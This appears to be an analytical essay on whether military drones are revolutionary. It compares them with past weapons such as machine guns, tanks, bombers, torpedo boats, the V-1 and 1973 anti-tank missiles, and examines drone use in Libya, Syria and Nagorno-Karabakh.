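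France had its own tanks in battle by April 1917. Germany built only about twenty and relied mainly on captured British ones, but it quickly found ways to counter tanks, including wider trenches, field guns firing directly at them and a large anti-tank rifle. In 1940, Germany used tanks more effectively than any other country.

When Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, it had about 2,400 tanks. The Allies had more than 3,000, and many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns. Germany's advantage was in how it organised its tanks. It concentrated them in ten armoured divisions with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers, and gave them radios and close air support. France also had some armoured divisions, but spread much of its tank force among the infantry. German tanks reached the Channel on 20 May, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

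Germany's defeat of France in 1940 fits the definition of a revolution in military affairs better than the machine gun does, because the new methods mattered more than the hardware, which both sides had. But it too had several causes. The French high command had sent its best mobile reserve towards the Netherlands, away from where the Germans broke through. Infantry and engineers, with heavy air support, largely carried out the decisive crossing of the River Meuse, and most of the tanks crossed afterwards.

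Germany's rivals needed two or three years to catch up. The United States created an armoured force in July 1940, and the Soviet Union, which had broken up its large tank formations in 1939, was using new ones competently by 1943. Defenders learned to place minefields and anti-tank guns in several belts, with reserves behind them. At Kursk in July 1943, the Germans attacked such a defence and lost more than 700 armoured vehicles without breaking through.

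The tank gave Germany control of most of western Europe for four years. Beating France in six weeks probably made Germany's leaders bolder, and they expected to beat the Soviet Union in a few months. The lasting gains went to the Soviet Union and the United States, which could both build far more tanks than Germany.

Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2025, likens drone swarms to the blitzkrieg of 1940 because they disrupt how armies plan whole campaigns. Fried also doubts that they will dominate for long, because countermeasures are developing quickly. The comparison is imperfect, since tanks restored movement to a war that firepower had brought to a standstill, whereas drones have so far mostly restricted movement.

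Drones may also have ended the era of massed armour that began in 1940. A mid-2026 article from the Hoover Institution calls massed armoured attacks suicidal inside the drone kill zone. It does not conclude that armies can do without armour, because drones have proved less useful for taking and holding ground. It suggests that tanks could return if armies win control of the air at low altitude, possibly alongside ground robots that cost about $24,000 each. In *Why Mechanized Warfare Will Still Be Decisive in the Next Land War*, Rutter and Paul (2026) write more confidently that "Mechanized warfare is not dead."

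### The aircraft

Italian pilots scouted and dropped small bombs in Libya in 1911, and all the major armies had aircraft when the First World War began. The first important use of aircraft was reconnaissance. Cosby reported that they had made it impossible to keep the position of large bodies of troops secret, much as people now say of drones. Dodge recounts that Cosby also saw the first responses, which were camouflage, deception, anti-aircraft guns and fights between aircraft.

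The larger claims came after the war. In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that no defence could stop bombers, and that a few days of high explosive, fire and gas would make civilians demand peace. He calculated that if one bomb destroyed a circle 50 metres across, 100 bombs would destroy a circle 500 metres across, and ten aircraft could carry them. The areas are equal (100 × 25² = 250²), but the bombs would have to land without gaps, overlaps or misses. In 1941 a British review of photographs found that when crews believed they had attacked the target, only about one in three bombers had come within five miles of it.

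Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". In 1937, British planners thought German bombing might kill 600,000 people in sixty days. These fears contributed to Britain's caution during the Munich crisis of 1938 but did not prevent war the following year. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in nearly six years of war.

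Baldwin was literally right, since most bombers on most raids did reach the area of their target. But radar and fast fighters, which he could not have foreseen in any detail, helped defenders inflict heavy losses. In an October 1943 raid on the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, the American air force lost 60 of 291 bombers, and it had to suspend deep raids without fighter escort. The forecasters' larger mistake was to underestimate how well people would cope with bombing. People took shelter, put out fires and went back to work. Lee's claim that 10,000 small drones could wipe out half a city leaves out such responses, as Douhet's calculation did, although a modern drone is far more accurate than a bomber of 1940.

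After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey examined what nearly 2.7 million tons of Allied bombs had done in Europe. It estimated that they had killed at least 305,000 German civilians, and found that they had badly damaged morale but that workers had mostly kept working. German arms production kept rising until the middle of 1944. The bombing became more effective once the Allies had long-range escorts and concentrated on fuel and transport. Output of aviation fuel from Germany's synthetic plants fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September. The survey called Allied air power decisive in western Europe. This was still much less than Douhet had promised, because the campaign took years, the Allies lost tens of thousands of aircraft, and large armies were also advancing on Germany from both sides.

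Aircraft succeeded more clearly at sea. In November 1940, 21 slow British biplanes put three Italian battleships out of action in harbour at Taranto. On 10 December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* in the open sea, although both ships were under way, with room to turn and guns manned. A battleship's guns reached about 20 miles and a carrier's aircraft about 200, so the battleship often could not get close enough to fight. Better anti-aircraft guns increased the attackers' losses but did not restore the battleship's dominance.

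The shift from battleship to carrier meets even the strict definition that Wirtz borrowed, under which a revolution makes existing means obsolete or subordinate. But it didn't help poor countries, because carriers, like battleships, were expensive. Britain, the United States and Japan all had carriers by the 1920s, and the advantage went to the country that could build the most. The United States completed more than a dozen large carriers during the Second World War, while Japan completed only a handful. If drones shift power towards weaker states, it will be because they are cheap, so the carrier is not a precedent for that shift.

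### Biddle's case against the weapon

Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University who studies why armies win, thinks people overrate the weapons in all these cases. He argues that since about 1914, firepower has been lethal enough to destroy any army standing in the open. In his view, battles are decided by how well troops avoid exposing themselves, through dispersion, cover, concealment and suppressive fire, and by whether they can still attack while doing so. He summarised this case in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023). Vandenbroeck's *The Ukraine Trenches* reposts the longer essay behind it, which gives worked examples.

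One volley from an artillery battalion can wipe out a company of 100 soldiers massed on a 200-yard front. If the company spreads over 1,000 by 200 yards, it may lose fewer than ten. If it is partly hidden and the shells land off-centre, it may lose five. Similarly, an undisturbed anti-tank missile crew can destroy seven tanks in five minutes, but a crew that has to take cover and move between shots may destroy one or none.

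Trevor Dupuy, an American soldier who turned combat records into statistics, stated the general rule in a line quoted by the Dupuy Institute: "Firepower kills, disrupts, suppresses, and causes dispersion." Biddle's figures show how far armies have dispersed. Nineteenth-century armies packed 2,500 to 25,000 troops into a square mile of battlefield. By 1918 the number had fallen by a factor of ten, and by 1945 by another ten, to between 25 and 250. The mid-2026 Hoover Institution article puts 10 to 30 infantrymen on the line in a typical square kilometre of the active front in Ukraine, or about 26 to 78 per square mile. The two sets of figures may not measure the same kind of area, but they give no obvious sign that drones have broken the older trend.

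Hiding is relatively easy, but an army that does nothing else cannot take ground. Advancing requires infantry, armour, artillery and engineers to work together on a large scale, and many armies never learn to do this. Biddle therefore expects the same weapons to produce both breakthroughs and stalemates, depending on the attackers' skill and the depth of the defence. In 1918 German infantry broke through three times with almost no tanks, while in 1944 British tanks failed to break through in Operation Goodwood in Normandy. In Ukraine, Russia took more than 42,000 square miles in the first month, and Ukraine retook 2,300 around Kharkiv that September, but other attacks failed. Hungarian Conservative's *How the Lessons of the War in Ukraine Are Reshaping Future Battlefields* quotes Biddle's summary, "a mix of successful offense and successful defence".

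His best-known evidence is a comparison of tank losses.

| Army and period | Tanks lost, as a share of those at the start |
|---|---|
| Britain, Amiens, four days in 1918 | 98% |
| Germany, 1943 | 113% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union, 1944 | 80% |
| Russia, first 350 days from February 2022 | 50–96% |
| Ukraine, first 350 days from February 2022 | at least 51% |

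Loss rates can exceed 100 per cent because factories replaced lost tanks during the year. Hardly anyone called the tank obsolete in 1918 or 1944, so Biddle sees no reason to call it obsolete now because of similar or lower losses. He makes the same point about aircraft. Germany lost 251 per cent of its starting air fleet in 1943, while Russia lost fewer than 100 of some 2,200 military aircraft in almost a year and a half.

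The comparison is weaker than it looks because "lost" does not mean the same thing in every row. At Amiens the number of British tanks fit for action fell from about 414 on the first day to 6 on the fifth. That drop almost exactly matches Biddle's 98 per cent, so his figure very probably includes breakdowns. Roads to the Great War (2018) gives a count by the tank officer J.F.C. Fuller showing that 887 of 1,993 armoured vehicles went to salvage in the last hundred days of that war and only 15 were beyond repair. The low figure for Russia is a count of tanks that analysts could identify in photographs as destroyed, damaged, abandoned or captured. The Goodwood losses, more than 30 per cent of British armour on the continent in three days, are better documented. The Dupuy Institute's *Tank Loss Rates in Combat* (2016) explains that Dupuy took his figures for that battle from a 1946 British army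 study.

Loss rates also depend on how often an army risks its tanks. If crews keep them hidden because drones would destroy them, losses fall, but the tanks are also less useful. A low loss rate therefore doesn't prove that tanks are safe from drones.

A Dupuy Institute account of the fighting at Sidi Bou Zid, Tunisia, in 1943 better illustrates Biddle's main point. An American unit lost 46 of its 52 Sherman tanks there in a few hours. According to the account, no shot went through a Sherman's front armour, and the feared German 88-millimetre gun hit only one tank. Ordinary 50-millimetre rounds hit the rest, presumably from the side or rear. The Americans had driven into a trap, and a better tank might not have saved them.

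Biddle's artillery comparison has more serious problems. He estimates that Ukrainian guns caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, against three in the Second World War and two in the First, and reads this as slow, steady growth. He divides 85 per cent of 146,820 Russian losses by 1.65 million rounds, which gives 7.6 per hundred. The essay as reposted describes those losses as deaths, while the rate for the First World War also counts the wounded. If there were three wounded for each death, the figure for Ukraine would be about 30, well above the trend. If the Ukrainian ministry's count already included the wounded, the estimate stands. In either case, the calculation depends on artillery causing most of the casualties, and drones now cause most of them.

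Cheap drones also pose a difficulty for the theory itself, because part of the protection from dispersion is economic. Biddle notes that a $100,000 guided shell is too expensive to fire at two men in a foxhole. For the same money an army can buy 200 FPV drones at $500 each. These drones can also follow a man or fly through a doorway, so cover that stops shell fragments may not stop them. Dispersion still limits how many people one drone can kill, but two soldiers are no longer too few to justify the cost of an attack.

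### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Biddle wrote in 2023, before drones were doing most of the killing, but others have since restated his position for the current war. A December 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs attributes the success of small drones to unusual conditions: neither side controls the air, both lost their best armoured formations early on, and neither has managed a large combined attack since mid-2023. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* cites a similar caveat by the defence scholar Michael O'Hanlon, who says drones dominate because the front is static. An attacker who could choose among many routes would meet far fewer of them, since nobody can place tens of thousands of FPV drones everywhere.

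An early 2026 article in War on the Rocks cites the historian Jeremy Black's remark that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry". On this account, mounted knights dominated medieval warfare because the institutions that had trained disciplined Roman infantry had collapsed. Drones might likewise dominate in Ukraine because both armies are bad at manoeuvre. Another War on the Rocks article also treats drones as substitutes for capabilities both armies lack.

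Drones may dominate because neither army can manoeuvre, or neither army may be able to manoeuvre because drones destroy any force that gathers to try. The order of events gives Biddle's side some support, since both armies had lost their best formations before FPV drones were plentiful. But it doesn't explain why, years later, neither has been able to rebuild and use such formations. The opposing case, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), cites the trouble Iranian drones have also caused American and Gulf forces, which have modern aircraft. Those were mostly long-range drones, however, and no first-rate army has yet tried to break through a front full of FPV drones, so it is still unknown whether one could.

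### Why an advantage fades

In 1996 the strategist Colin Gray listed reasons why the American lead in precision weapons and information technology would not last. Wirtz thinks those reasons still hold and applies them to drones. Gray's first reason was that opponents study the methods that beat them, so a successful method can stop working as they learn to counter it. Technology also spreads, especially when it comes from commercial industry. An army that relies on a new system is also exposed to that system's weaknesses, which for drones often means the radio link.

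Gray expected older weapons to survive alongside the new ones, and Wirtz sees this happening in Ukraine. Drones at the front reportedly work better when artillery disrupts the enemy's jammers, damages air defences and forces infantry to take cover. Wirtz can imagine a well-equipped combined force, with countermeasures and drones that hunt other drones, pushing through before the defender's drones have much effect. He also attributes Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases more to ingenuity and daring than to the drones.

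Gray also warned that change is not linear and that historical analogies mislead. Planners in the 1990s wanted to fight the 1991 Gulf War again, only better, but within a few years the United States was using drones to hunt individual militants. Wirtz guesses that hypersonic missiles with very small nuclear warheads will overshadow drones.

These reasons concern how long one side keeps an advantage, and have little bearing on whether fighting changes for good. The machine gun's owners had lost their advantage by 1914, but infantry never went back to attacking in dense lines. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Thinking about Military History in an Age of Drones, Hackers, and IEDs* adds that adopting a weapon first may bring no lasting benefit, while adopting it last is almost always disastrous. Drones could easily follow this pattern.

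### What analogy cannot prove

Three cases are too few to show how often the first user of a new weapon loses its advantage. Even if the advantage faded in all three, and the three were a random sample of new weapons, that result would occur about one time in twenty if advantages faded only 37 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The record is therefore compatible with advantages fading almost always or well under half the time.

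Machine guns, tanks and aircraft are also a biased sample, because people remember the weapons that turned out to matter. Writers looking for a precedent for drones seldom choose poison gas, which also terrified armies when Germany first used it on a large scale in 1915. Masks reduced its effect within months, and it caused only a small percentage of the war's deaths.

The choice of precedent largely determines the conclusion. Someone who picks the machine gun will expect drones to favour defenders, while the tank suggests a breakthrough once armies organise properly, and someone who picks the bomber may expect ruined cities. It is also hard to know how far drone warfare has developed. After Cambrai, a sensible observer could have dismissed the tank because it broke down and its gains were lost within a fortnight. Even with hindsight, specialists disagree about what made the older cases revolutionary.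 Horowitz, Pettyjohn and colleagues were still debating the question in October in *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?* (2026).

None of the three weapons chose its own targets, and each needed a trained crew, so they are a poor guide to what full autonomy would do. They do suggest that some outcomes, such as quick copying and partial defences, are normal for new weapons, and the burden of proof is on anyone who expects drones to be an exception.

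| Test | Machine gun | Tank | Aircraft, before nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much one attack can destroy | Hundreds of men caught in the open | A section of front, when massed with other arms | A battleship with a few dozen aircraft; large parts of a city with hundreds |
| Whether defence works | Largely: trenches, artillery, suppressive fire and dispersed attacks | Often: mines, anti-tank guns and deep defences with reserves | Partly: radar and fighters caused heavy losses, but some bombers always arrived |
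| Who can get it, and how fast | All major armies within 31 years of its invention | Several powers by 1918; rivals matched German methods two or three years after 1940 | All major armies by 1914, but only rich states could afford large bomber or carrier fleets |
| Whether it changes who wins wars | Yes in some colonial wars; rarely between industrial powers | It helped Germany to beat France but did not save it from larger producers | It contributed greatly to Allied victory, together with armies and navies |
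| Whether it changes which wars states dare to fight | It made colonial conquest cheaper and did not deter war in 1914 | Early success probably encouraged Germany to invade the Soviet Union | Fear of bombing made Britain more cautious in 1938 but did not prevent war |

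## History: cheap weapons expected to defeat expensive ones

Machine guns, tanks and aircraft mostly favoured whichever country could build the most of them. Drone enthusiasts often make the bolder claim that a weapon costing hundreds or thousands of dollars will make tanks and warships costing millions a waste of money. People expected something similar of torpedo boats in the 1880s, flying bombs in 1944 and anti-tank missiles in 1973. All three did less than their supporters hoped, though only some of the reasons apply to drones.

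### Torpedo boats and the Jeune École

A self-propelled torpedo hits a ship below the waterline, where its armour is thin or absent. Launching one does not require a heavy gun, so a small steam-driven boat could carry enough explosive to sink a battleship. France had the world's second-largest navy but little hope of matching Britain's, and a group of French officers and writers known as the Jeune École ("Young School") argued that it did not need to. *French Torpedo Development before 1914* (Madsen, 2021) explains that they put the torpedo at the centre of naval strategy because it seemed to let a weaker navy challenge a stronger one.

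The school expected torpedo boats to drive British battleships away from the French coast while fast raiders attacked merchant ships. According to War on the Rocks, the journalist Gabriel Charmes predicted that insurance would become too expensive for ships to sail. Because Britain depended on imported food, the school expected it to make peace without a fleet battle.

Admiral Théophile Aube, the group's leading figure, became navy minister in 1886 and stopped work on several battleships. An 1881 law had freed the French press. The Naval Review's *What does the French ‘Jeune Ecole’ theory teach us* describes how journalists with no naval training took up the cause and members of parliament adopted a simplistic version of it. The result was years of waste and confusion in shipbuilding, according to the University of Queensland's *Naval History as Intellectual History*.

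Torpedo craft were a real threat, however. In 1891, during Chile's civil war, a torpedo gunboat sank the armoured frigate *Blanco Encalada* at anchor. The British naval historian Julian Corbett, who was not a follower of the Jeune École, wrote that the torpedo had given small craft "battle power" for the first time.

Navies responded with light guns that fired quickly enough to hit a fast boat, and with larger, faster escorts called torpedo boat destroyers. They also hung steel nets around ships at anchor. Open Forum's *The fate of Russia’s navy does not invalidate ours* says that within a decade quick-firing guns seemed to protect fleets near the coast fairly well. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy, when Admiral John Fisher took command of Britain's Mediterranean Fleet in 1899, he reorganised its tactics around hitting torpedo boats before they got close enough to fire. The boats'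 main weakness, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Are Mahan and Corbett Still Relevant*, was that battleships and destroyers could see them coming. Early torpedoes ran only a few hundred metres, so a boat had to cross open water under fire.

These answers did not make battleships as safe as before. Fleets needed escorts and had to be careful near an enemy coast at night. In 1904 a Russian squadron was so afraid of torpedo boats that it fired on British trawlers in the North Sea and killed some of the fishermen. The Navy League adds that quick-firing guns later had mixed results against real attacks. Destroyers soon carried torpedoes themselves and grew into substantial warships, so the cheap weapon partly led to another expensive one.

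The submarine overcame the torpedo boat's main weakness because it could approach unseen. In September 1914 one German submarine sank three British cruisers in about an hour and a half. Charmes's war on trade came close to working in April 1917, when German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, but Britain then grouped its merchant ships into escorted convoys. The most successful submarine campaign against trade was the American one against Japan in the Second World War, and the United States had the stronger navy. Torpedoes dropped by aircraft did most of the damage at Taranto and to the *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*. The Jeune École correctly saw the torpedo's potential but chose the wrong vessel to carry it, and it expected the end of the battleship more than fifty years too early.

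Like torpedo boats, explosive naval drones are small, cheap and hard to see at night. They have no crew, so a navy can send many of them on attacks that few sailors would survive. But a drone has to reach the ship, whereas a torpedo boat could fire from a distance and turn away. This gives the ship's guns longer to hit the drone, so quick-firing guns and escorts should still help. According to Open Forum, navies have been preparing for attacks by small craft since suicide bombers in a boat damaged the American destroyer *Cole* in 2000.

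### The V-1 flying bomb

The V-1, Germany's pilotless flying bomb, had a simple jet engine. A gyroscope and compass kept it on course, and a small propeller on the nose measured the distance flown until the controls put it into a dive. Most V-1s took off from fixed ramps in northern France. According to *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British official history, the Germans planned to launch about 500 on the first night, 12–13 June 1944, but managed only ten, and four reached England. Three days later they launched 244 at London in about fourteen hours.

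Germany fired 10,492 V-1s at Britain by the end of March 1945, according to Kenneth Werrell's history, *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*. About 2,000 crashed soon after launch. The defenders observed 7,488 and brought down 3,957 (53 per cent), while 2,419 reached London. The missiles killed 6,184 civilians, about 0.6 per launch, and seriously injured nearly 18,000.

The interception rate rose sharply during the summer. Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded the defences and flew against the missiles himself, explains why in *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (1948). V-1s flew too high for light guns, but too low and fast for crews who had to turn heavy guns by hand. The best fighters were only slightly faster than a V-1 and had about five minutes to catch one over land. Fighters chasing missiles also strayed into the belt of guns south of London, where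 the gunners sometimes fired on them.

On 13 July Hill ordered all the guns in the belt to the coast and barred fighters from the area around them. He did this without asking his superiors, who later told him he would be personally responsible for the result. The move involved 23,000 people, yet the heavy guns were ready in four days. On the coast their radar worked better, and most of the missiles they hit fell into the sea. The gunners could also use proximity fuses, which set off a shell near its target and were too dangerous to use inland. Werrell reports that they were about five times as effective as older fuses. Better American radar sets and aiming computers arrived at about the same time.

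In the first week after the guns moved to the coast, 204 of 473 missiles reached London, a worse result for the defenders than the week before. In the second week just over a quarter got through. On 28 August the defenders brought down 90 of 97, though Brodie gave slightly higher figures for that day. Werrell puts the average interception rate at 42 per cent before the move and 59 per cent after it. The guns hit 17 per cent of their targets in their first week on the coast and 74 per cent in the last days of the main campaign.

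Allied armies overran the French launch sites at the beginning of September. The defence had largely succeeded by then, but the ground advance ended the main attack.

### How a losing weapon can win on cost

A British study of November 1944 estimated that the V-1 cost the Allies £3.80 for every pound it cost Germany. The Allies lost £1.46 of this in damage and production, and spent £1.88 on bombing launch sites, depots and factories, £0.30 on fighters, and £0.16 on guns and other static defences. Werrell thinks that including the defence of Belgian cities and all of Germany's costs would reduce the total to about £3.

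Fighters and static defences together cost £0.46, less than half of what the attack cost. Bombing accounted for nearly half of the defender's total cost, and much of it achieved little. Hill found no statistical link between raids on the newer launch sites and the rate of fire, although attacks on storage depots did reduce it for short periods. The study therefore shows that a frightened government may spend a great deal on other responses to cheap missiles, not that shooting them down has to be expensive.

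Even the total ratio of 3.8 may be too high. Wartime reports, apparently including this one, assumed that a V-1 took 800 to 1,150 hours of labour to build. The post-war US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated 7,500 hours for the thousandth missile and 3,500 for the ten-thousandth. If the true figure was three times what the study assumed, and labour made up most of the German cost, the ratio falls to about 1.3. The V-1 probably still cost the Allies more than it cost Germany, but perhaps not much more.

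The V-1 did not change the war. Its cost ratio did not account for how much each side could spend or what the spending achieved. The Allies had far more to spend, and Hill calculated that operations against the V-1 and the V-2 rocket used about 8 per cent of the bombs, by weight, dropped in the western theatre. Germany was short of fuel and aircraft, and Albert Speer, its armaments minister, later said that the effort put into the V-1 could have produced 3,000 fighters. The damage was mostly to houses, and Hill noted that supplies kept flowing to the Allied armies in France.

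The United States learned that a cheap missile can become expensive in quantity. American engineers built their first copy of the V-1 within about three weeks of receiving salvaged parts, and the air force soon wanted 75,000. Planners then found that the programme would cost $1.5 billion and take up a quarter of the shipping available for the European theatre. According to an earlier report, the programme would also cut bomb production by 17 per cent. Factories had delivered about 1,385 missiles when production ended in September 1945.

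A Shahed resembles a V-1 in its simple construction and its use against cities. Its warhead is much smaller and it flies at less than a third of the speed, but its guidance is much better. With working satellite navigation, it can aim at a particular transformer. V-1s launched from the ground in July 1944 missed their aiming point by about eight miles on average. If they scattered around that point in the usual bell-curve pattern, each had about a one in 80,000 chance of landing within 50 metres of it, and Germany built only some 30,000.

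The V-1 also flew straight and level from a known ramp, so the defenders could place their guns in its path, whereas a drone can take off from a truck and follow an indirect route. Hill thought the Germans' main mistake was expecting such missiles to work without control of the air, because Allied aircraft could attack the places where crews stored and fired them. Mobile launchers weaken that argument considerably. Germany also had trouble learning from its misses. It had no aerial reconnaissance over London and relied partly on British-controlled agents, who sent misleading reports of where the missiles fell. Modern operators can often check the damage with a camera or a satellite image and adjust their methods.

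### Anti-tank missiles in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Egypt planned for its infantry to cross the Suez Canal, advance 8 to 16 kilometres and dig in with anti-tank weapons while anti-aircraft missiles protected them, according to The National Interest's *What the Arab-Israeli War of 1973 Can Teach Us Today*. The most important new anti-tank weapon was the Soviet Malyutka missile, which NATO called the Sagger. It weighed about 11 kilograms, and a soldier steered it with a joystick connected to a wire that unwound behind the missile. It could hit a tank up to three kilometres away, while a rocket-propelled grenade was accurate to only one or two hundred metres.

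In 1973, Israeli tank crews expected to scatter the Egyptian infantry and counterattacked without infantry or artillery support, as The National Interest's *The Yom Kippur War Was a Deadly and Highly-Mechanized Hell (Israel Won)* describes. The division guarding the canal started with just under 300 tanks and lost more than half of them in about a day. Many observers concluded that a missile carried in a suitcase had made the tank obsolete.

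The Israelis adapted within days. A Sagger took about 26 seconds to fly three kilometres, and the soldier steering it had to keep both the missile and the tank in view throughout. If the tank crew noticed the launch, they could drive behind cover or shoot at him. Artillery and infantry could also force him to take cover, and even a brief distraction might make him miss. Warrior Maven's *Is the Mighty Tank Obsolete* says these methods greatly reduced Israeli tank losses. Losses also fell because later Israeli attacks met weaker defences, since the first Egyptian troops across the canal had taken anti-tank weapons from other units.

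On 14 October Egyptian tanks advanced beyond their prepared positions, and Israel destroyed or captured more than 200 of them. Israeli forces began crossing the canal the following night, led by a division that had suffered devastating losses at the start of the war (Jennings, 2023, *Crossing under Fire*). By the end of the war Israel had lost about 1,000 tanks, including those it later repaired, and the Arab armies had lost 2,400 armoured vehicles, according to The National Interest's *Israel Nearly Went Nuclear to Win the 1973 Yom Kippur War*. Post-war studies generally attributed most tank losses to the guns of other tanks, so the missile probably did less of the damage than its reputation suggests.

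American officers studied the war closely. General William DePuy, who ran the US Army's new training and doctrine command, concluded that weapons had become much more lethal, that well-trained crews who fired first had a large advantage, and that tanks needed infantry, artillery and air defence around them. His lessons shaped the army's doctrine for the rest of the Cold War, according to the Modern War Institute's *Penetrate Disintegrate and Exploit* (2024), and *The Big Three Revisited* argues that they probably still apply in Ukraine. Tanks kept their role, but new ones had better armour and cost more, and armies could no longer safely send them forward alone.

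A fibre-optic FPV drone is in some ways a long-range Sagger. A person steers it through a thread that nobody can jam, and it costs far less than a tank. But the FPV pilot watches through the drone's camera and may be in a cellar many kilometres away, so shelling the ground in front of the tanks, which worked in 1973, does not reach him. The drone can also search for a target, circle round and hit the thin armour on top. Combined arms could still protect tanks, but they would have to include ways of finding pilots and destroying drones in the air.

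Work on defences against drones has started. The Hoover Institution lists steel mesh, explosive armour, jammers and automatic defences on vehicles, netting over supply roads, and drones that hunt other drones. It adds that these defences will have to cost less than the drones they destroy.

### Does the pattern predict anything?

All three weapons caused a shock, were countered, and then became an ordinary part of warfare. Drones may not follow this pattern, because they differ from the earlier weapons in ways that affect how well countermeasures work.

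| Weapon | Guidance | Scale of production | Speed of redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo boat, 1880s | Crew steers within sight of the target; torpedo runs straight | Hundreds of boats across Europe's navies | Years |
| V-1, 1944–45 | Autopilot follows a course set before launch | About 30,000 | Months |
| Sagger, 1973 | Soldier steers by wire while watching the target | Thousands | None during a war of less than three weeks |
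| Drones in Ukraine | Mostly a remote pilot with a camera; software flies some final approaches | About 10 million a year in Ukraine alone | Weeks |

Drone makers respond to each new defence, so a counter that works in the spring may not work in the autumn. By contrast, the Israelis faced the same missile throughout the 1973 war, and the V-1 changed only slightly while the defences against it improved. Ukraine now uses about 9,000 drones a day, according to the Hoover Institution. That is not far short of the number of V-1s Germany fired at Britain in the entire war, though most of the drones are small.

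The pattern is very little help in predicting how long a counter will take. An adequate one took about ten days for the Sagger missile in 1973, eleven weeks for the V-1 in 1944, and ten years, mostly in peacetime, for the torpedo boat. FPV drones have dominated the front in Ukraine for around three years, with two armies trying desperately to stop them. This is some evidence that they are a harder problem than the V-1 or the Sagger was.

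The cases are also selective. The National Interest's *What Military Planners Can Learn from the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* draws the lesson "Never declare a weapon dead", but militaries did eventually give up horse cavalry and battleships. The EurAsian Times recalls that in the early 1920s the American airman Billy Mitchell argued that bombers could sink battleships and that a thousand bombers cost no more than one battleship. Most of the navy dismissed him, but the Second World War largely proved him right. If "absorption" covers everything from a minor nuisance to the slow disappearance of the battleship, no outcome could contradict the pattern.

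Each counter exploited a particular weakness, and the weapon became much more dangerous once someone removed that weakness. Submarines could fire torpedoes while hidden. After 1945 one official assessment judged the V-1 too easy to counter to be worth developing further, but better guidance later turned the same idea into the modern cruise missile. Later anti-tank missiles no longer needed a soldier to steer them all the way to the target. For drones, the obvious weaknesses are the radio link and the need for a pilot, and autonomy could remove both. It would not make a small drone fast, tough or able to carry a large warhead, so lasting defences are more likely to come from cheap ways of shooting drones down than from jamming.

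None of the three weapons won a war for the weaker side, but Egypt did benefit from the 1973 war. President Anwar Sadat wanted a limited success that would force Israel and the United States to negotiate, and he got one in the first week of fighting. Israel learned to deal with the Sagger before the war ended, but Egypt still recovered all of Sinai under the 1979 peace treaty. Drones could similarly help a state that wants a limited gain and can get it before its enemy adapts.

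## Observed wars: drones on the ground front

Several armies have fought with large numbers of drones since 2019, so some of these expectations can be checked directly. In Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, most of the attention went to large drones that fly at medium altitude, launch small guided weapons and return to base. In Ukraine, small, single-use FPV drones have come to matter much more.

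### Large drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues explain the first three wars by extending Biddle's theory of land warfare to the air. They argue that better radar, electronics and guided missiles made the air as deadly from the 1960s as Biddle thinks the ground had become by 1914. In General DePuy's words, "what we see we can hit; what we hit we can kill". Since then, aircraft and air defences have competed to find each other while staying hidden.

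Both sides find this difficult. A radar has to transmit to detect anything, and its signals reveal its position. Trenches protect infantry from fire along the ground but do little for a radar under attack from above. The attacker has to know where the radars are, jam or deceive them, and keep its own communications working. Calcara and colleagues expect the side with better training, electronic warfare and supporting equipment to win this contest, whether or not the aircraft carry pilots. They argue that if drones were revolutionary, drones would get past air defences with few losses, weaker sides would gain the most from them, and close combat would become unnecessary.

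In 2019, Libya's internationally recognised government, backed by Turkey, fought General Khalifa Haftar's forces for control of Tripoli. The United Arab Emirates, Russia and Egypt backed Haftar. Observers recorded more than 1,040 drone strikes between April and November. Turkey gave the government twelve TB2 drones that summer, but Haftar's Russian-made air defences destroyed nearly all of them within a few months. In November, Turkey sent anti-aircraft missiles and a powerful jamming system. The missiles shot down Haftar's drones and the jamming system blinded his radars, so the government's drones could fly again. The government still held Tripoli in mid-2020, although it had lost 22 of its 24 drones.

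Turkish forces also did well around Idlib in Syria in early 2020. They located Syrian soldiers partly by hacking their phones, jammed their air defences and attacked them with drones and artillery. When the Syrians switched from phones to paper messages, Turkey abruptly lost much of its advantage.

The 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war looks like the strongest evidence for a drone revolution. Azerbaijan attacked the Armenian-held territory on 27 September and won in 44 days. Its drones destroyed around sixty air-defence systems early in the war, and Armenia lost about a third of its tanks. Azerbaijan had converted old An-2 biplanes into remotely piloted decoys. Armenian radars revealed their positions when they switched on to track the decoys, and Azerbaijan attacked them with missiles and exploding drones.

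Calcara and colleagues attribute much of this success to Armenian weaknesses. Most of Armenia's air defences were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, with poor links between them, and its troops moved in large groups, in the open and in daylight. Better Russian jammers and missiles brought down some drones later in the war, but they arrived too late. The most important battle, for the town of Shusha, involved few drones because fog kept them away. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces walked for five days through forests and ravines, then fought some 2,000 Armenians in the streets at close range.

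Azerbaijan was also the richer side. It spent $2.2 billion on defence in 2020, against Armenia's $638 million, and Turkey supplied it with drones, jammers and experienced personnel. Calcara and colleagues conclude from the three wars that drones did not favour attackers in general, did not help weaker sides catch up with stronger ones, and did not replace infantry.

There is good evidence that large drones need a lot of support, but the evidence that drones don't help the weak is less convincing, because stronger sides usually have more of every weapon. Testing that claim requires knowing how much drones add to each side's chances, which can't be determined from three wars in which foreign patrons supplied much of the equipment. The findings are also hard to transfer to small drones. Losing 22 out of 24 TB2s is a disaster because each costs several million dollars, whereas an army that uses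 FPV drones expects to lose nearly every one it launches.

### Ukraine before the millions

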